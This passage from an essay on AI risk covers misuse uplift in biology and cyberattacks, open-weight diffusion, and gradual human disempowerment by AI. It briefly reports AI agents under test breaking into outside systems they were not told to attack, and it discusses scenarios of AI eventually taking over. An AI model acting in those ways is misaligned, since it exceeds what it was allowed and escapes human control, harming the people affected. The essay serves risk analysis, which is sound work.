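The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly slow an attacker, and an attacker does not need AI that matches people at everything. People who fear early misuse therefore reject the first premise of the single-window argument, which is that AI well below human level cannot do damage comparable to a takeover.

### What the person supplies

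An AI system that took control by itself would have to make the plan, obtain money and equipment, and deal with anyone who resisted. A person who misuses AI can do most of this themselves, so the system has to supply only what they lack. A well-funded group with trained staff may lack the answer to one hard technical problem, while a lone amateur may lack several years of training. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's abilities that comes from having an AI system, and the concern here is uplift in the ability to cause harm.

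Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. By the mid-1990s Aum had more than 10,000 recruits, some with expertise in science and technology, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Most groups with such aims are much less competent, and Nielsen fears that AI will give competence to people who already have the intent. But he assumes that superintelligence exists, so his essay explains the mechanism without showing that a weaker system would be enough.

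An AI system short of human level might still be enough for a catastrophe through misuse, because it can be superb at some cognitive work and poor at the rest. Current models fit this description. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on work that combines biology with software skills.

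Models do much worse at other parts of a biologist's job. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Models were also 26% to 46% less accurate on the similarly named *LABBench2* (2026) than on an earlier version with less realistic research tasks.

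These weaknesses would probably stop an AI from running a biological research programme alone. They are less of an obstacle to a person who can make the decisions the AI makes badly.

### Attempts and successes

A simple model shows how the risk from misuse depends on the number of people involved. Suppose people make N serious attempts at a catastrophic attack in a year, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success in the year is

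1 − (1 − p)^N.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values of N or p.

| Case | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 100 | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| AI leads to ten times as many attempts | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
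| Both | 1,000 | 0.014% | 13% |

When the result is small, it is close to N × p, so multiplying the attempts by ten has about the same effect as multiplying the chance of success by ten. A modest uplift can therefore matter less than an increase in the number of people who try. If one user in ten million would attempt an attack, a tool with 100 million users would lead to 10 attempts, and one with a billion users would lead to 100.

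The true relationship between access and attempts is less regular. A company that vets its users will exclude some of the people most likely to attack, so removing the vetting could increase the number of attackers by a larger proportion than the number of users. AI could also raise N among people who already have access, by convincing them that an attack they had thought impossible is feasible. If they are wrong, N rises and p falls.

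The new attackers may also be less capable than the old ones. Suppose the original 100 attempts each have a 0.014% chance of success, but the 900 extra attempts each have only a 0.001% chance. The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 2.3%, far below the 13% in the table.

The attempts also aren't independent, because many attackers may follow the same AI's advice. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the advice is sound. If it is, each attempt has a 0.14% chance of success, and if it isn't, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 0.014%, but the chance of at least one success among 1,000 attempts falls from 13% to about 7.5%. If the advice is sound, though, several attackers may succeed in the same year.

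### What the biology trial found

The best direct evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

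The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI really had doubled the odds of success.

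The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. It did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced participants' chances of success or more than doubled them.

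The illustration above applied 1.4 to a whole attack, but the estimate is for a single task. Gains could in principle compound: if three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. But the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, again with a wide interval. The trial provides little evidence about how often a real attack would succeed, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

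One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If a lack of tacit knowledge were the main barrier, better chatbots would not help much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different problem in the participants' conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, however, only 29 went on to use an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had failed at a planning step they could have done entirely on a computer, and the models had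 often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models. Evidence from computer-based tasks suggests a larger uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But novices using AI can still perform much worse than the models do alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves.

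*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' inexperience, and argues that some harmful uses of biology would need only basic laboratory skills. The paper and the reanalysis both come partly from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological attacks. The trial does not settle the matter, because its participants had eight weeks and a determined attacker might have years.

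### What the developers have concluded

AI companies have to decide how to protect a model before anyone can run a trial of this kind on it. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. The companies thought it too risky to wait for proof that the models gave such help.

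Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a safety report from June 2026, is more definite about skilled attackers, judging that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It also concludes that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons.

The biology trial tested novices, so it is not evidence against this judgement. Suppose we apply the attempts model to just five skilled groups, each with a 1% chance of success in a given year. The chance of at least one success is about 4.9%, and if AI doubled each group's chance, it would rise to about 9.6%. Giving the same AI to thousands of people who could not use it would add much less. How much of the danger comes from wide access therefore depends on whether novices or experts gain more from AI, and most of the evidence on experts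 comes from the AI companies themselves.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is stronger, because testers can let an AI attack a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

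AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

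The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. No staff try to stop the attack, and the AI is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The testers also gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it was inside their networks, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Experts testing Astra on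 a hardened web browser and operating system saw it discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks.

The designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and the company has a commercial interest in the model's reputation and in reassuring customers about its safety. But the designation also delayed parts of Astra's development and required OpenAI to restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, so it is less likely to be mere advertising.

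OpenAI treats misuse and unauthorised action by a model as separate risks. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack, but such incidents are evidence about alignment and control rather than misuse.

Attempts at hacking also need to be counted by attack rather than by attacker, because one person with an AI agent can attack many networks at once, while a person in a laboratory can do only so many experiments. A full run of the 32-step attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. N can therefore grow quickly without more attackers, as long as the existing ones can pay for the computing power.

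None of these tests shows that a group with AI's help could cause a catastrophe. A company can usually recover from an intrusion within weeks or months. To kill as many people as a major war, a cyberattack would probably have to disable electricity, water or hospitals across a large area and keep them from recovering. AISI and OpenAI have shown only that AI can do difficult parts of such an attack, in one case against well-protected software.

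### Why a dangerous ability stays available

OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September, with stronger protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get round the company's rules on hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra doesn't refuse must still get past automated filters and monitoring. OpenAI can also ban users or withdraw the model.

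These protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or modify the model on private computers. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take back the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the open release of models with dangerous capabilities therefore creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

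Measurements support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the most capable open models had averaged four months behind since January. On cyber tasks, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

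The delay between closed and open models varies with the task. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, only three months after a closed model first did so. But it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious level of exploitation, which the leading models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average.

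An average delay of four months may therefore understate how long the most dangerous abilities take to spread. The delay also depends on developers continuing to release their best models, which they could stop doing. AISI does not predict whether open models will match the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If they do, the danger will remain after more advanced models appear. A model that could help with an attack in 2026 will be just as able to help in 2036, though it will look primitive by then. More people will probably be able to run it as computing power becomes cheaper. In the attempts model, safeguards on the best closed models can keep N and p low for a while, but after an open release only measures outside the AI itself can reduce them.

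This undermines a natural version of the single-window view, in which the danger is highest wherever the most capable system is. For misuse, the important moment may be when a sufficiently dangerous ability becomes freely available, even if the leading companies have much more capable models by then.

### Terrible or existential?

People who hold the single-window view can accept all this and reply that misuse of such systems would be terrible but would not end civilisation. Nielsen himself distinguishes disasters that kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people from human extinction, but he discusses them together because the first might lead to the second through war or the collapse of infrastructure.

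His argument for extinction depends on what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill everyone or nearly everyone. He says nobody yet knows of one, but he expects superintelligence to speed up science enough to find one, if any exists. Current AI might help a person repeat what a skilled laboratory can already do, but that is much less than discovering such a technology.

Aum Shinrikyo also shows that an attacker can solve the technical problem and still kill far fewer people than the weapon could. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in Aum's possession to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. An attacker still has to use a weapon effectively and avoid discovery. The threat of a contagious disease would be harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the disease could spread without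 further effort by the attacker.

The seriousness of the objection therefore depends on whether the single-window view covers only existential catastrophe or also recoverable disasters. The case that AI below human level could cause an existential catastrophe through misuse is weak, but the case that it could cause a recoverable disaster is much stronger. The argument's first premise needs the wider sense, because killing a large part of humanity would surely count as damage comparable to a takeover.

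A recoverable disaster could also affect crunch time. If an engineered pandemic killed millions of people in the years before human-level AI, governments might place strict controls on AI development, or they might hand more power to AI systems in the emergency. It is hard to know which is more likely, but people would enter crunch time with weaker institutions and probably less money for safety research.

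### Whether defences catch up

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own argument is that societies usually respond to new dangers as they appear. For each technology whose harms proved hard to manage, such as leaded petrol, he thinks there are thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He doubts this would work after a sudden jump in capability, because institutions would not have time to adapt.

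For cyberattacks, defenders have roughly the delay between closed and open models to prepare. During those months, they can use the best systems to find and fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools. Each fix permanently reduces what an old model can do, at least against organisations that install the fix. An open model might therefore become less dangerous over time even if it stays in circulation. But new software will contain new flaws, and some organisations will install fixes late, so the benefit would be uneven.

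Biological threats are harder to defend against, because people cannot download protection against a disease, and vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to produce. Governments have started to act. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has put £100 million into a laboratory whose work will include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The article also cites a warning from RAND, an American research organisation, that no single safeguard will be enough.

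### A peak or a floor

How misuse changes the risk profile depends largely on whether defences catch up. Suppose a new ability adds a hazard of 1% a year. If defenders eliminate the hazard after three years, the ability creates a small early peak, with a total risk of about 3%. If they never reduce it, the ability permanently raises the hazard rate, and the total risk over 50 years is about 39%. If they reduce it gradually, halving it every five years, the total is about 7%. How fast the hazard falls can therefore matter far more than its exact starting level.

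A succession of dangerous abilities could produce many such peaks. If the next ability became freely available before defenders had dealt with the previous one, the peaks would merge into a nearly constant level of elevated risk.

A floor of misuse risk would threaten the single-window view only if it lasted long enough before human-level AI arrives. Suppose misuse adds a hazard of 1% a year for six years, roughly the wait that Cotra's forecast implies. Suppose also that the window that follows has a cumulative hazard of 0.2, and that no danger remains after it. The six years would then account for about 23% of the total hazard, and most of the risk would still fall in the window. If the wait were 30 years, it would account for 60%. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has more reason to worry about misuse of weaker AI, unless the delay also gives defenders time to reduce the yearly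 hazard.

The danger of misuse may also continue after the window. Nielsen argues that one well-aligned superintelligence would not end it, because other people would have reasons to build systems without its restrictions, and the techniques for making a safe system are easy to adapt for a less safe one. On this view, misuse would stop only if somebody prevented people from getting such systems, or if defences were good enough to withstand them.

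## How could people lose control gradually, with no decisive moment?

Gradual disempowerment could happen through many ordinary decisions to let AI do what people used to do. Most of those decisions would look sensible to the people making them. Disempowerment could happen this way without an attacker, which catastrophic misuse needs, or a system able and disposed to seize power, which an AI takeover needs.

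*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published it in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions depend on people for nearly all their work. A factory needs staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to repeat it. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than elections or boycotts, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

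Governments' dependence on people has also limited how bad things can get. They have seized property, abolished rights and organised genocides, but they still needed people to grow food and carry out orders. Governments that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

AI could remove this limit. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, an organisation can neglect people without suffering for it. Organisations that keep people in jobs that AI does better will lose out to competitors that replace them.

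### The economy

Today people produce most of what the economy supplies and buy most of it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and the share of output paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers, from farmers to baristas, gain by supplying it, and can pay for it because other people find the customer's own work useful.

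Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep finding work that machines cannot yet do, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually both choose the tasks and do them, leaving people no other work to move to.

Firms would have several reasons to replace workers with AI quickly. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay social security contributions and obey minimum-wage laws for human staff, but face few similar costs for AI. Students and employers who expect AI to take over a kind of work will stop investing in the skills for it, so people may become less competitive before the AI arrives.

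Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose human income grows by 3% a year, while the part of the economy that AI runs for its own operations starts at the same size and grows by 5%. After 100 years, people would be about 19 times as rich, but their share of the total would have fallen from half to about 13%.

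In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford enough of them, even if entertainment was nearly free. Owning shares in those businesses might help, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership protects people for long in a fast-changing economy. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

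### The state

Governments depend on citizens for money, force and administration. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. They contrast these countries with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs its citizens' taxes less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

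Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, half of it from taxing labour. AI then reduces labour income by 75%. If the tax rate stays the same, labour now supplies 12.5 units. To hold total revenue steady, the government must collect 87.5 units from other sources instead of 50, an increase of 75%, and most of the increase would probably have to come from companies that own or use AI.

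| | Before | After, with revenue held steady | After, with lost pay also replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Other revenue | 50 | 87.5 | 200 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 100 | 212.5 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 50% | 12.5% | about 6% |

Citizens would lose bargaining power if AI did much of their work and companies paid most of the taxes. When workers' taxes supply half the government's revenue, a general strike cuts off that half directly and also reduces company taxes, because companies without workers make little profit. If workers' taxes supplied only an eighth, a strike would directly cut off only that eighth, and AI would keep many of the companies running. The government would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests, and would have more reason to please the companies that supplied most of its revenue.

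Redistribution would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on the state. In the example, workers took home 150 units after tax before the change and 37.5 after it. To replace the missing 112.5, the government would have to quadruple its other revenue to 200. Workers would be no poorer on average, but three-quarters of their income would come from a payment the government could stop. It might never do so, and citizens would still have votes and courts, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding their work.

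The same change could affect the use of force. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they may stand aside during a revolt if the government has mistreated the communities they come from. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make their cooperation less necessary and might let a government break up protests before they had any effect. A small group could use these tools to seize power, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about governments that adopt them only because they work well or because rival states have them.

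Politicians might also keep their formal powers while losing most of their real influence. They might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If the law became too complex to understand without AI, citizens could not easily criticise it, and people reviewing an AI decision might rely on AI to do so.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, including beliefs, customs, values and art, as something that evolves. Ideas spread from person to person, and those that help people, such as recipes or ways to settle quarrels, often spread further because the communities that use them do well. Harmful ideas can last a long time, usually because they offer their followers something in return, but an ideology that destroyed its followers would tend to disappear with them.

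This protection weakens if AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves. The paper gives an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an emotional and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Users then found that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

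People may welcome much of this change. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from others, and once much of social life goes through AI, people who avoid it miss out on that part of social life. Human art might even flourish. The authors compare its possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose communities have relatively little influence in the countries around them.

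AI could also speed up cultural change by testing huge numbers of messages to find those that hold people's attention or change their minds. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and online propaganda, but they might not have time to become as wary of more persuasive messages.

### How each change weakens resistance to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence governments, companies and voters have on one another can spread harm as well as limit it. A government might protect workers from the market, and voters might restrain both governments and companies, but companies can also influence voters and governments. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence public attitudes and the law. AI companies could do this too, and companies that invest heavily in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

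Suppose AI has replaced many workers in one country. The workers have less money for unions, political parties and newspapers, while AI companies have more money for lobbying. The government relies increasingly on those companies for revenue, so it hesitates to restrict them. Voters might demand restrictions anyway, but many of them now get their news and advice from the companies' products, and some oppose any limits on the AI companions they have grown close to. Without restrictions, the companies replace more workers.

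Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If citizens ask the state to protect culture from AI, they give officials more control over what everyone reads and says. If they make government more responsive to voters, they also make it more responsive to whatever persuades voters, including AI. A country that restricts AI while others don't may fall behind, and the most powerful economies may then be those where people have the least influence.

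### Why no system has to seek power

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem for people choosing careers, describes how people might gradually hand control to AI. A financial firm does better than its competitors by using AI traders, and a politician wins elections with the help of AI advisers. Both gain power at first, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials want to change a public service but do not understand the AI running it well enough to do so.

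The AI systems in this story have done what their users asked, without deceiving anyone or trying to gain power. Often that meant pursuing profit or votes, which are only roughly related to what is good for people. If a company asks an aligned AI how to cut costs, the AI may correctly advise replacing staff, and a company that rejects this advice may lose to a competitor that follows it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their users is not enough, though critics reply that aligned AI could also help people notice the problem and act together to stop it.

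### When the loss becomes catastrophic and permanent

Losing human control would not necessarily be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might live happily in a society run by benevolent AI, or might freely choose to leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy successors. The danger is that people could give up control without intending to, in a way few would endorse.

Absolute disempowerment is more clearly a catastrophe. If people cannot get food and energy or defend themselves, they may die out even if no AI is trying to kill them. Relative disempowerment is more debatable. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss, even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards goals it had chosen. But it would not meet Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition of an existential catastrophe if people remained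 rich and contented.

The loss could become permanent because it would remove the usual means of correcting mistakes. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the workers, and a revolt will probably fail if AI runs the police and the army. By the time the harm was obvious, people might have lost the skills to do the work themselves. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they would have no alternative to the AI systems, the systems would be powerful enough to stop them, and almost every actor in the world would by then be an AI that did not want to go back.

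Nobody knows when recovery would become impossible. Kulveit and colleagues list how to find such tipping points as a research question. The point may come earlier in some countries than in others, or earlier for the economy than for the state, and it may pass without any public sign.

### Many small harms and a sudden collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller AI harms, none of which requires superintelligence, gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster.

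Her main example is a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible by 2040. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have divided the world economy. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people no longer say what they think.

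Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. People who have long distrusted official information cannot agree on what is happening or what to do. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A simple model, not Kasirzadeh's, shows why an attack that society would once have survived might now destroy it. Suppose one serious shock occurs each year and causes a collapse only if it is larger than society's resilience, R. If shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that larger shocks are rarer, the chance of collapse in a given year is e^(−R). This chance is about 0.09% when R is 7, 0.67% when R is 5, and 5% when R is 3. The fall in R from 7 to 3 increases the risk more than fiftyfold,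 even though the shocks are no worse than before.

In this scenario, nearly all the deaths might occur within a few months, but the best chances to prevent them might come years earlier, when people could still repair institutions and infrastructure. Stopping one cyberattack would leave society just as vulnerable to the next shock.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society's institutions stop working after an identifiable event. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, people gradually lose any say in what those institutions and the economy are for, and this can happen without a final event. The institutions may still work very efficiently, and the economy may keep growing.

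Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. That connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but a weaker reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild. She also allows for a weaker hypothesis that is easier to defend, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

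### Older versions of the idea

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished a "bang", a relatively sudden disaster that causes extinction, from a "whimper". In a whimper, an advanced civilisation survives but slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value.

His main example was competition between uploaded human minds or machine intelligences, which could copy themselves almost instantly and so evolve far faster than people. Those that spent some of their resources on play, or anything else without economic value, would lose ground to those that did not. If property rights were nearly perfect, they might keep their wealth while their share of the total shrank, but otherwise they might die out. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

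Bostrom suggested taxing the more ruthless competitors, but saw that this would fail if some societies refused to take part. He thought the only solution might be a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. He also thought the process might be impossible to stop once it started, so near-term choices could determine an outcome in the very distant future. The harm in his whimper scenario is therefore spread over a long period, but people may have only a short, early period in which to prevent it.

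The first of two scenarios in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or a company might increase its customers' wealth on paper without giving them more control over real resources. People's reasoning about what kind of future they want would gradually lose influence to systems trained by trial and error to improve the measurements.

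Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano described what would happen if people failed to align AI. In reply to comments, he wrote that this stage "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and suggested that AI systems might openly take over about a year after people had lost the ability to steer events.

Other forecasts are also much faster than the word "gradual" suggests. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity would go extinct by gradually handing the Earth over to AI. He placed four-fifths of this probability between 2030 and 2040 and expected the last people to die by 2050.

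If Critch's timing is right, most of the risk would still fall within a decade, about as long as the window in Plan A. Gradual disempowerment would spread the risk over several decades only if AI took over work slowly and continued until people had little left to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pace but doubt that AI will take over that much work.

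## How strong is the case for gradual disempowerment?

Few critics of gradual disempowerment dispute its starting point, that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever remove this need. Others accept that it might but reject the conclusion that people would lose power, because they think people would fight the change or well-advised leaders would stop it. It is also unclear whether the process would be gradual.

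### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people would do about their own decline. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that feedback in both scenarios only makes the danger worse. This is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues allow that voters might demand restrictions. They also discuss revolts, though mainly to explain why police equipped with AI would defeat them.

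Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the outcome. In one, people act on what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, lay-offs caused by bad management can turn the public against AI if people believe AI caused them.

Such beliefs can grow into organised movements. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost work or independence to it. His precedents include the Luddites, who attacked power looms in 1811–12, and the rioters who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, activists have gone on hunger strike against frontier AI, and American screenwriters have demanded rules to protect them. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled,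 which may make them better at organising than earlier machine-breakers.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers may soften the shock of job losses, while the Chinese government can control both how companies deploy AI and what people say about it. Within each country, some people may grow attached to AI companions while others may rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

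Jedlička proposes a "social singularity" as an alternative to a smooth decline. This is a sharp break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, and it could happen before any such system exists. If enough people believed an intelligence explosion was coming, they might force governments to prevent it, which would make the forecast false.

But resistance depends on leverage, and it is unclear how much leverage people would still have. Screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. Strikes and refusals to obey orders achieve much less once AI can replace the workers and soldiers. The Luddites had little lasting direct effect even though employers and the state still depended heavily on people. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the people in power for decades, and he does not specify when his mechanisms would decide the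 outcome.

The best answer to this worry is Jedlička's point that people who foresee losing their leverage have a reason to use it while they still have it. But they would need enough warning, and in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, each step looks sensible when people take it. Jedlička himself notes that the harm from fossil fuels became clear only after economies already depended on them. His paper is therefore a good reason to expect conflict along the way, but a weaker reason to think people would win it.

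### Would good advice be enough?

Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, makes the fullest case that people would notice the drift and stop it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he argues that the most convincing versions of the danger either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people firmly in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

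His economic argument is that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them little to save or spend. Governments could also tax AI income heavily. Because people would still have the money, they would also decide which AI-made films and ideas succeeded.

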